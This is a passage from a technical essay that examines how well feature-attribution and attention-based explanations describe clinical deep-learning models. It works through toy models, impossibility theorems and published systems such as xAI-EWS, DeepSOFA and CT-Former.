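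The same system can use both scales. Bakumenko and colleagues combine a network for vital signs with one for clinical notes, and apply integrated gradients to each network's output probability. A weighted sum of the two networks' standardised log-odds gives the final prediction, so the split between vital signs and notes is exact and needs no attribution method. The median share of the vital signs was about 63%. These shares are calculated from absolute values, so they do not show whether the vital signs raised or lowered the patient's risk. They are also in different units from the hour-by-hour attributions, so multiplying a vital sign's attribution by 63% would not give its contribution to the final risk.

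## What an attribution leaves out, shown mathematically

For the toy patient with abnormal breathing and lactate, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give bars of 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate. A clinician may want to know how far the risk would fall if lactate returned to normal, but cannot tell from these bars because very different models can produce them.

### Three models with the same bars

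Put two other models beside the original one:

$$f = b + 2\max(0,\; b + l - 1), \qquad g = 2b + l, \qquad h = 4b + 3l - 4bl.$$

All three give the normal patient a score of 0 and the patient with both abnormalities a score of 3. Subtracting 2 and converting to a probability, as before, gives these risks:

| Breathing | Lactate | Risk under *f* | Risk under *g* | Risk under *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
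| normal | normal | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| normal | abnormal | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| abnormal | normal | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| abnormal | abnormal | 73% | 73% | 73% |

With the normal patient as baseline, the attributions are 2 and 1 in every model. To see why, write $v_b$ for the score when only breathing is abnormal and $v_l$ for the score when only lactate is. Averaged over the two possible orders, the Shapley value of breathing is

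$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\big[v_b + (3 - v_l)\big],$$

which equals 2 whenever $v_b - v_l = 1$. Lactate then gets the remaining 1. The two scores are 1 and 0 under *f*, 2 and 1 under *g*, and 4 and 3 under *h*. The bars fix the gap between them and leave their level open. Integrated gradients also gives 2 and 1 for all three models.

The same chart is therefore compatible with three different answers to the clinician's question. If lactate returns to normal while breathing stays abnormal, the risk falls from 73% to 27% under *f* and to 50% under *g*, but rises to 88% under *h*. If breathing returned to normal instead, the risk under *h* would stay at 73%, even though breathing has the longer bar. Model *h* is contrived, but a points score such as NEWS2 adds up its items as *g* does, and a network with hidden units can easily behave like *f*.

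Removing one measurement at a time works better for this question, even though the results may not add up to the score. Setting lactate to normal lowers the score by 2 under *f* and by 1 under *g*, and raises it by 1 under *h*. Shapley values split the shared points in *f* between the two measurements, which hides that those points depend on both.

A display could instead give the combination its own bar. Model *f* would then have 1 for breathing, 0 for lactate and 2 for the pair, while *g* would have 2, 1 and 0. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes networks that use a related idea, giving attributions to groups of features, and proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions of one correlated group. The number of combinations makes this difficult for a hospital display. A model with 33 features has 528 pairs and even more groups of three.

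### The patient used for comparison

The bars also depend on the baseline. For model *f* and the same patient, they are:

| Baseline patient | Baseline score | Breathing | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both normal | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| abnormal breathing, normal lactate | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| normal breathing, abnormal lactate | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the middle row, breathing gets an attribution of 0 because both patients breathe abnormally fast, so breathing cannot explain the difference in their predicted risk. This comparison could be sensible for a patient with chronic lung disease who always breathes fast. But it would mislead a clinician who took the 0 to mean that breathing does not affect the model's prediction, because a return to normal breathing would cut the predicted risk from 73% to 12%.

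SHAP software usually compares the patient with a whole population. In its common form, it compares the patient with each member separately and averages the resulting bars. Suppose that on a general ward, nine in ten patients are normal on both measurements and the tenth has abnormal breathing only. The bars are then 1.8 for breathing and 1.1 for lactate. On a respiratory unit where two in ten are normal on both and eight in ten have abnormal breathing only, the bars are 0.4 for breathing and 1.8 for lactate. The top factor changes from breathing to lactate, although the patient, the model and the risk score are the same.

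### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

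The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range around the patient that the user is asking about. Its second assumption is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a function made of two straight pieces outside it. Networks of reasonable size with max(0, ·) units meet the second assumption.

One feature is enough to show how the proof works, because completeness then leaves only one possible attribution:

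$$\phi = f(x) - f(x').$$

Suppose a patient's pulse is 112, the baseline is 75, and we want to know how the score behaves between 102 and 122. Two models both give a score of 2 at 112 and 0 at 75, so the bar is 2 in both cases. Between 102 and 122, one model's score rises by 0.05 per beat and the other's falls by 0.05 per beat. Below 102, each score falls in a straight line to 0 at 75. If the pulse settles from 112 to 102, the risk goes from 50% to 38% in the first model and to 62% in the second (again subtracting 2 from the score to get the log-odds). The size of the bar is also arbitrary, because raising the score at 75 from 0 to 5 changes the bar to −3 without changing the score anywhere between 102 and 122.

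Linearity carries this construction over to models with many features. For any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, some model in the family has both. A rule for reading the bars then cannot be reliable for the whole family. Say that a clinician wants to tell models whose score falls as the pulse settles from models whose score rises. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest success rate on the falling models, and specificity its lowest success rate on the rising ones. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

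$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of the falling models can be guaranteed to recognise no more than 20% of the rising ones, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

This means that two common inferences are not guaranteed: that a positive bar means the score would rise if the feature increased, and that a bar of zero means the model does not respond to the feature. The inferences can still be correct. They are sound for linear models, and for small enough changes the plain gradient is a reliable guide even in complicated models. The theorem limits what the bars can tell us about the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP does satisfy completeness and linearity.

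The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined a family of simple one-feature polynomials and found that the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether it had a notable effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular rather than image data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. The tables covered wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, so near-chance performance on a hospital network is a plausible extrapolation, but nobody measured it there.

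Some newer methods lack at least one of the properties the theorem assumes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, but this does not show that they are reliable.

A clinician can also infer more from an attribution if they know more about the model. If they knew that the toy model was a weighted sum, they could conclude from bars of 2 and 1 that it must be *g*, and that normal lactate would mean a risk of 50%. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. Its definition starts with all the models the user considers possible that give this patient this score, then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative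 if removing them rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other patients.

By this definition, SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth, and explaining any finite number of additional patients does not help. Gradients are informative only if there is a limit on how fast the model's slope can change. The SHAP results concern trees and sums of trees, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is more direct evidence for deep networks. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply facts about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. They consider informativeness a minimum requirement that does not guarantee an explanation is useful in practice.

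### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered records. For the three toy models, one extra run with lactate set to normal returns 27%, 50% or 88%, depending on the model. For the two pulse models, a run with the pulse set to 102 is enough.

It takes more runs to find out whether the model responds to a feature anywhere in a range. Let *δ* be the width of the range, *ε* the smallest change in the score that matters, and *L* the steepest slope that the model can have. A change of size *ε* cannot then be squeezed into an arbitrarily narrow strip, so random sampling will eventually hit it. With *n* randomly chosen values the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

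$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

If the fraction is one tenth, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features searched together. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That would take 20 seconds at a thousand runs a second, which is feasible for one patient but slow for a screen that refreshes for a whole ward.

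A display built this way would include a line such as "with normal lactate: 27%". Someone has to choose in advance which changes to show, and clinicians will not all want the same ones.

### Measurements that move together

An altered record may also describe a patient who cannot exist. Mean arterial pressure is always lower than systolic pressure, but if a patient has a systolic pressure of 180 and a mean of 125, resetting only the systolic value to 120 puts the mean above it. Training on real patients does not constrain what a network outputs for such a record. This problem can arise in practice because some deterioration models take systolic, diastolic and mean pressure as separate inputs, including those compared in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The same study gives dependence among vital signs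 as one reason why different models and methods rank different features highest.

Shapley values face this problem at every step, because each step treats some measurements as absent. There are two main ways to define the score *v*(*S*) when only the features in *S* are known:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

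Here $x_S$ stands for the patient's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features. The marginal version fills in the remaining features from all patients in the reference population, while the conditional version uses only patients who share the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, and KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal one.

An extreme ward shows what is at stake. Half of its patients have abnormal breathing and abnormal lactate, and the other half have neither. On this ward the models *f*, 3*b* and 3*l* give identical scores to every patient. For a patient with both abnormalities, the attributions for breathing and lactate are:

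| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 3*b* | 1.5 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 3*l* | 0 and 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The model 3*b* does not use lactate, and its average score on the ward is 1.5. If this patient's lactate is known to be abnormal, breathing must be abnormal too, so the expected score rises to 3, just as it would if breathing were known directly. The conditional version therefore gives half of the credit to lactate. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this form to argue that the marginal version is the right one, and that KernelSHAP's approximation is therefore better than the definition it approximates.

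The marginal version has a different weakness. To explain *f*, it uses the model's scores for patients with only one of the two abnormalities, and this ward has no such patients. A developer could change those scores, and therefore the bars, without changing any real patient's score. Günther and colleagues proved a similar result: when two features always have equal values, marginal SHAP values give no information about the model's predictions for real patients.

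Marginal values are suited to finding out which inputs the model responds to, and conditional values to finding out how much knowing a measurement changes the expected score. If a screen is labelled only "SHAP", the reader can't tell which kind it shows.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the conditional values as the truth and measured KernelSHAP's error against them. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features and a model made of decision trees, the average error per feature was 1.182. A version that modelled the dependence between features reduced it to 0.199. In a simpler simulation with three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. For one customer in real banking data, KernelSHAP showed one group of features as lowering the risk of default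 the most, while the new method showed the same group as raising it the most. Nobody knows the true values in that case. Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional target, so they would not accept 1.182 as a measure of error.

Aas and colleagues also recommend summing the attributions of strongly correlated features and showing one bar for the group. On the extreme ward, that bar would be 1.5 in every row of the table, which removes the dispute but also hides which measurement the model uses.

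A hospital that retrains its software could move from 3*b* to 3*l* with no change in accuracy, and the top factor would switch from breathing to lactate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked the proof by computer. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put breathing first for 3*b* and lactate first for 3*l*, but a ranking that is stable under retraining must be the same for both. A stable ranking that favours neither model has to leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found feature rankings that were unstable in this way in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models. For an equal mix of 3*b* and 3*l*, the average is 0.75 for each feature, which fairly reflects what the data support but wrongly describes whichever model the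 hospital is running.

### Changing an input and treating a patient

Even if clinicians knew exactly how the model responds to its inputs, they could not predict the effect of a treatment such as oxygen from that alone. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) examined a neural network that predicts serious alerts on hospital wards within the next eight hours. Both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition ranked oxygen flow rate among the network's five most influential features.

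Suppose a high oxygen flow rate raises a patient's risk score because nurses give more oxygen to sicker patients. Entering a lower flow rate in the record would then lower the score, but turning down the oxygen itself could kill the patient. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a clinician who read it as advice would do harm. Brankovic and colleagues state that the patterns these methods reveal are not causal and that, although one may happen to be, users should not expect it.

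Janzing and colleagues use one symbol for the patient's true state and another for the number that enters the algorithm. Their argument for marginal Shapley values is causal, but the only cause and effect in it are the software's input and output. Günther and colleagues describe the corresponding misreading, in which a SHAP chart can lead a doctor to treat the bars as a guide to how the patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

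A real treatment also changes several inputs together. Giving less oxygen would lower the patient's saturation, which is also an input to the model, so the score might go up after all. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes attributions that include these indirect effects. Computing them requires knowing which features influence which, and on a ward the influence runs in both directions because low saturation leads a nurse to increase the oxygen, which then raises the saturation. Even with that knowledge, these values explain only changes in the prediction. Finding out whether the patient would do better requires a trial or a study designed to estimate treatment effects.

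### What defenders claim

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's workings. They argue that people rely on doctors' explanations even though these often don't match how the doctors reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. On their view, a clinician needs a functional understanding of the model, meaning some ability to anticipate how the output will change when the inputs do. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

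Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this inference has no guarantee. The two findings are compatible, since the theorem covers every model in a rich family and the experiment used particular models. But a hospital can learn whether the inference holds for its own network only by testing it. Hatherley and colleagues also want clinicians to have information about how developers built the system and how reliable it is, which would help them justify a decision in a way that the bars alone could not.

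*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) usefully frames the disagreement by treating an explanation as a statistic of a model, just as an average is a statistic of a set of measurements. An average measures the center of the data but not its spread. Likewise, bars of 2 and 1 show specifically how Shapley's rule divides the 3 points that separate this patient from the baseline. Despite their negative results, Günther and colleagues consider explanations useful as rough guides when developers explore data or look for faults in code.

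One such use is to compare attributions across groups of patients, which can hint at an interaction that a single chart does not show. Under *f*, the bar for abnormal lactate is 1 in a patient whose breathing is abnormal and 0 in a patient whose breathing is normal, while under *g* it is 1 in both. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, made such comparisons to predict falls from the Scottish records of 245,614 people. They fitted a complex model and compared its SHAP values between groups, such as people under and over 65, to find 221 possible interactions. They then added these to a conventional statistical model whose terms anyone can inspect. Its concordance index, a measure similar to the AUROC for the time until an event, rose from 0.805 to 0.811 on patients kept out of the fitting. The gain is small,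 but this test does not depend on the SHAP values being right.

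## Published deep-learning systems and how to read their displays

The theorems do not rule out an attribution method working well on a particular hospital's neural network, so a good deal depends on what developers have shown about their own systems. Developers typically publish accuracy figures for thousands of patients but worked explanations for only one to three.

### xAI-EWS: the predictions

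Lauritsen and colleagues developed xAI-EWS (explainable AI early warning score) using data from all 163,050 hospital admissions of adults from four Danish municipalities between 2012 and 2017. Its temporal convolutional network takes hourly averages of 33 features over the last 24 hours. "Temporal" means that a filter at a given hour uses only data from that hour and earlier ones. The stacked layers can combine readings from the whole day. For each of three illnesses, the developers trained separate models for onset and for 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours before onset.

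| Illness | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 h before | Average precision at onset | Average precision 24 h before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A day before sepsis, the model has an AUROC of 0.80 but an average precision of only 0.08. Ranking patients at random would give an average precision about equal to the share of patients with sepsis, roughly 0.02. Most of the explanations on the screen a day ahead would therefore belong to false alarms. The lead times are also known only in hindsight, so ward staff can't know whether a patient is 3 hours or 24 hours from sepsis, or which of the five models would suit that patient.

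How an illness is defined also affects how to read an explanation. The data lacked the blood-oxygen measurements that normally define lung injury, so the developers counted the first use of a breathing-support mask instead. Strictly, the "lung injury" model predicts that staff will start using the mask, and its explanation applies to that prediction.

### Reading the timeline

In the timeline for the patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, the rows run from the highest average relevance to the lowest. Dot size shows relevance, while colour shows only how unusual a value is, from blue (the bottom 5% for that feature) through purple to red (the top 5%). Judging by the published ranges, dots turn red for breathing rates above about 22 per minute and pulses above about 107, so a pulse of 105 would not be red even though it scores a point on NEWS2.

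Lauritsen and colleagues describe high breathing rate, high pulse and low albumin as the most important predictors for this patient. The words "high" and "low" come from the recorded values. The squared-weights rule at the last step does not use those values, so a large blue dot does not show that albumin raised the risk because it was low.

Another puzzle about albumin is that its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in the paper's table of ranges are 25, 37 and 46 both in admissions with sepsis and in those without. If that is right, albumin alone could hardly separate the two groups, and the model must be using it in combination with something else or using the fact that someone ordered the test. The matching figures may also be an error, since the same table has pH values in a cell meant for lactate.

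The dots for breathing rate and pulse grow towards the most recent hours, which suggests that the model gives recent readings more weight. This is fairly credible because the network's design would, if anything, shift relevance towards the early hours. The network averages its outputs over all 24 hours, and an early reading can affect the output of every later hour, while the latest reading affects only the last.

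A nurse can reasonably conclude from the top rows that the sepsis output drew heavily on recent breathing rates and pulses, and can measure both again. The timeline does not show how far the risk would fall if the pulse settled. It also does not show whether the model responded to a fast pulse or a rising one, because a filter that detects a rise spreads its relevance over the hours it compares.

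### What the timeline leaves out

The positive-weights rule drops anything that lowers the output, which also distorts the credit given to the other measurements. Suppose three hidden units each read one measurement. Fast breathing adds 3 to the output, a fast pulse adds 2, and a normal blood pressure subtracts 2. The output is 3, and the rule divides it between breathing and pulse as 1.8 and 1.2. If the blood pressure then drops and its protective effect disappears, the output rises to 5, and breathing and pulse get 3 and 2. A nurse comparing the two screens would see larger dots for breathing and pulse, though neither had changed, and no dots on either screen for blood pressure, which had.

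The timeline also omits information from the model's last step. This step, called a softmax, converts the difference between two outputs, one for illness and one for no illness, into a probability. A difference of 1.16 corresponds to a risk of 76.2%. The developers pass relevance back from the illness output alone. Outputs of 1.16 and 0 give the same risk as outputs of 3.16 and 2, but the relevance adds up to 1.16 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. If a reassuring temperature lowered the risk by raising the "no illness" output, the timeline would not show it.

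Only ten of the 33 features appear, and the screen does not show how much relevance the other 23 hold. Features are ranked by their average relevance over the day, so one with low relevance every hour can rank above one with high relevance in a single hour. For example, a lactate result with a relevance of 6 in one hour averages 0.25 over 24 hours, so it would rank below a pulse with 0.3 in every hour. If ten features averaged at least 0.3, the screen would omit the lactate result, even though its dot would be the largest.

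Hourly averaging removes brief changes before the data reach the network. Systolic readings of 120 and then 80 within an hour become 100. Neither the score nor its explanation can then reflect the drop. A doctor who looks for the 100 in the patient's chart will not find it.

The developers relied on emergency doctors to inspect the explanations and did not test whether changing a highlighted measurement changed the score. They also discussed interim results with emergency clinicians throughout development to make sure that the models had learned at least some accepted relationships. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the later inspection weaker evidence, because if odd-looking explanations prompt revisions, the final ones will tend to look right to doctors whether or not they are faithful to the model. The three patients in the published timelines had risks of 76.2%, 90.4% and 83.8%,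 so readers cannot see how the display looks for a low-risk patient.

### Attention weights in DeepSOFA

Some developers build the explanation into the network. In *DeepSOFA*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2019) predicted hospital deaths from 14 variables drawn from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a points score for intensive care. They trained a recurrent network on 36,216 intensive-care stays in Florida and tested it on 48,948 in Boston, then trained on the Boston stays and tested on the Florida ones. The AUROC averaged 0.90 in both directions, against 0.78 and 0.79 for the death risks doctors normally read off a SOFA score.

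The network has an attention step, which decides how much each past hour counts. In the simplest version of this design, the network gives hour *t* a number $s_t$, converts these numbers into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the hours accordingly:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{log-odds} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the log-odds that the network's running summary at hour *t* would give by itself (leaving out a constant). A heat map of attention shows $\alpha_t$, but an hour's contribution is $\alpha_t v_t$. An hour with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if its $v_t$ is zero, and an hour with a large weight lowers the predicted risk if its $v_t$ is negative.

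In one published heat map, for a patient who survived, the network's attention weight settles on the fifth hour in intensive care and stays there for the remaining seven hours. Shickel and colleagues checked the record for that hour, found falling creatinine, rising urine output and improving consciousness, and concluded that these had contributed to the prediction of survival. The developers chose those three variables themselves, because the attention weights identified only the hour. It is also uncertain whether the fifth hour itself mattered, since the network's running summary at that point includes information from the first four hours.

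A second display shows the weight each hour received when its data arrived. The patient was a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who died after 112 hours, and Shickel and colleagues point to several changes in attention at the beginning and end of her stay. Only the late changes are evidence that the network weighted some hours more heavily than others, because the early ones could result from the arithmetic alone. The weights for the hours so far always sum to 1, so the first hour gets a weight of 1 on arrival. If the network weighted all hours equally, the second would get one half on arrival, the third one third, and the last less than 1%.

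The same patient illustrates the score. DeepSOFA put her risk of death at 50–80%, while the SOFA-based estimate stayed at 5%. The case is impressive, but a single patient who died cannot show how often survivors get similar warnings. The average prediction for survivors was 20–40%, in a population where about one in ten died.

Farah Shamout and colleagues' Deep Early Warning System (DEWS) similarly applies attention to a patient's recent vital signs. Here too, a dark band marks a high weight but doesn't by itself show whether those readings raised or lowered the score.

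### The dispute over attention

In February 2019, the month DeepSOFA appeared, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested in *Attention is not Explanation* whether attention weights deserve this kind of trust. They used recurrent networks that read text. Two of the tasks were to recognise diabetes and to tell chronic from acute anaemia, using the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients.

They first compared how attention and gradients ranked the words. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the hospital tasks it averaged between 0.38 and 0.47, so the two rankings put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was much higher, at 0.68 to 0.81, in simple networks that processed each word separately. Recurrent networks blend each word with its neighbours before attention is applied.

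They then looked for different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and usually found them. The formula above shows how this can happen. If three hours have $v_t$ values of 2, 1 and 0, putting all the attention on the middle hour gives log-odds of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and last. The two heat maps highlight different hours, but the predicted risk is the same.

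The result also held for clinical predictions. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted death within a year, readmission and other outcomes from hospital notes. For deaths, τ was about 0.34 in the recurrent network. Attention raised the network's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. But the network still reached 0.82 when the researchers replaced the learned attention weights with fixed ones from a word-counting regression and trained the rest of the network around them. The regression, whose weights anyone can inspect directly, also reached 0.82 on its own.

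Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlation with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. In their view, a trained network computes its attention from the patient's record, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each patient, describes a model that no one has trained. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

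Their most informative experiment gave attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out words that matter, they should help this model too. The table gives its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
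| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the recurrent network's weights were very useful, and the rival network's were much less so. For anaemia, the rival's weights were just as useful as the recurrent network's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the anaemia records containing a few informative words that any usable weights must cover.

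The rival network in the last row also weakens the defence of attention as explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it on all patients at once to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. With a milder setting than the one in the table, it matched the original's F1 score of 0.775 for diabetes, and its attention was still clearly different. They concede that this should make anyone cautious who wants a single faithful account of the model from attention. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

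That concession mostly settles the question for a hospital display, because a doctor who asks what moved the score needs a faithful explanation, and the defence shows only that attention carries some information about which inputs are useful. Later work has mostly tried to make attention more faithful or to use other methods instead. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports a finding by Serrano and Smith that attention multiplied by its gradient ranks words better than attention alone. This is expected in the simple design above, where the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $v_t$, so the product is the hour's actual contribution. *Order in the Court* (2021) relays a question from Bastings and Filippova about why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency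 methods already exist.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention still fails as an explanation. However, they judged it by whether it increased trust and reliance, and a faithful explanation of a bad model should reduce both.

Recent papers still disagree about attention, though more mildly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as partial transparency, but checks it by deleting the most attended sentences and seeing how the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models that were told to avoid a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the models failed and 1.2% when they succeeded, so attention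 did not distinguish failure from success. The paper calls attention a routing signal rather than a direct sign that a model used the information. The DeepSOFA heat maps are likewise best read as suggestions about which hours to test. Shickel and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Shares for vital signs and notes

Some systems make only the last step transparent. Bakumenko and colleagues, for example, predict deaths in intensive care by combining a vital-signs network and a notes network in a weighted sum. The system reports each network's contribution as a percentage share, which shows neither the size of the contribution nor whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Contributions of +1.2 and +0.8 to the log-odds give shares of 60% and 40%, but so do +1.2 and −0.8, and so do +0.03 and +0.02, which barely change the score. To interpret the percentages, a clinician needs each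 network's own risk estimate and the label showing whether the two estimates agree, both of which the system reports next to the shares.

Among the 2,448 test patients, the labels sorted risk well:

| Label | Share of patients | Average predicted risk | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks low | 78.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Conflict | 16.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% |
| Both networks high | 5.1% | 67.4% | 66.9% |

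The developers recommend focusing explanations on the conflicts, where one network predicts death and the other does not. But the combined score already places these patients in the middle, so labelling them as conflicts adds little information about their risk. The label also depends on a 50% cut-off for each network, and the notes network overstated risk. An output of 50% from that network corresponded to a real risk of about 19%, according to the published calibration figures. This probably explains much of why the notes network was the one predicting death in 360 of the conflicts and the vital-signs network in only 34. A doctor who opened the notes to find out what the vital signs had missed would often be investigating a disagreement caused by poor calibration.

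The paper's robustness test, which removes either the notes or the vital signs, is also a useful check on the shares. Average precision fell from 0.565 to 0.456 without the notes and to 0.473 without the vital signs, so removing the notes reduced it slightly more, even though vital signs had the larger share in the typical patient. These results are compatible because a share measures how much an input affects one patient's score, while the removal test measures accuracy across all patients. The removal test is therefore the better guide for a hospital deciding which data feed to protect.

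Bakumenko and colleagues say that their design lets clinicians verify the system's reasoning before acting on it. They measured accuracy, calibration and performance with a data source missing. The study involved no clinicians and did not test the hour-by-hour attributions inside each network, so it shows only that the final sum can be audited.

### A transformer said to open the black box

Nie and colleagues go much further in their claims for CT-Former, a transformer that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. They write that it "shatters the blackbox paradigm" by producing a matrix of causes. The matrix starts from ordinary attention weights *A* between time steps:

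$$B = \max(0,\; A W_c) \odot M.$$

$W_c$ is a table of learned weights, and *M* keeps only the entries in which an earlier time step influences a later one. The model adds up each column of *B* to score how much that time step affected later ones, then uses the scores to build a weighted summary of the patient's history.

The word "causal" is based on *M*, which ensures only that the supposed cause comes before the effect. This ordering rules out few non-causal relationships. For example, a doctor who suspects kidney trouble may order extra blood tests hours before the patient meets the definition of kidney injury. Those tests precede and predict the injury without causing it.

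Multiplying by $W_c$ mixes the columns of *A*, so a dark column for one hour in the matrix can reflect attention to other hours. The column for the latest time step contains only zeros because nothing comes after it, so the matrix cannot highlight the newest measurement, however alarming it is.

Much of the prediction bypasses the matrix, so the matrix cannot fully explain the score. CT-Former blends the weighted summary with a second one from a conventional transformer, a type of model that Nie and colleagues call an uninterpretable black box. In their comparison, the blend predicted better than either summary alone, which is a good reason to keep both.

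The CT-Former study measured accuracy thoroughly, but those results don't show how transparent the model is. On data from 18,419 patients, CT-Former had an AUROC of 0.887 at onset and 0.765 a day earlier, compared with 0.854 and 0.724 for the best of the nine other models tested.

The developers support their claim of transparency with a match between the matrix and TimeSHAP in one patient. The matrix had dark columns 10, 7 and 3 hours before the prediction, and TimeSHAP identified two of those hours, 7 and 3. Three columns picked at random from the last ten hours would include both about one time in fifteen. The developers also selected the patient, whose injury the model had predicted correctly, so the match is weak evidence even that the matrix describes the model.

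They also find it reassuring that creatinine had the largest attribution. High creatinine was among the leading signs of kidney injury in the Danish system too. But both studies define kidney injury partly by a rise in creatinine, so almost any accurate model would rank it high. Readers can therefore learn little from its high rank about how the rest of the model works, although its absence from the top of the list would have been alarming.

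The attributions for breathing rate and carbon dioxide are more interesting, because neither measurement is part of the definition. Nie and colleagues interpreted them as a sign that the model had detected the body's response to failing kidneys, in which acid builds up in the blood and the patient breathes faster to get rid of carbon dioxide. That explanation holds only if the carbon dioxide pressure was low. The attribution shows only that the reading raised the predicted risk, and a high pressure in a patient with failing lungs could also have raised it.

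## Tests of explanations against models and patient records

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing or removing measurements and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies. They can also test whether the explanation is plausible by checking the patient's record to see whether the top factor matches what later went wrong.

### Matching the top factor to the alarm

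Brankovic and colleagues tested explanations against the records of adult ward patients at a Brisbane hospital. The hospital's system raises a red flag when a patient deteriorates and records which measurement triggered it. The researchers trained models to predict a red flag in the next eight hours. For each correct prediction, they compared the top factor in the explanation with the trigger of the first red flag that followed. They counted a minimum, average or slope of a vital sign as that vital sign.

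| Model and method | Top factor matched the trigger | Top factor was administrative | Match rate without those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

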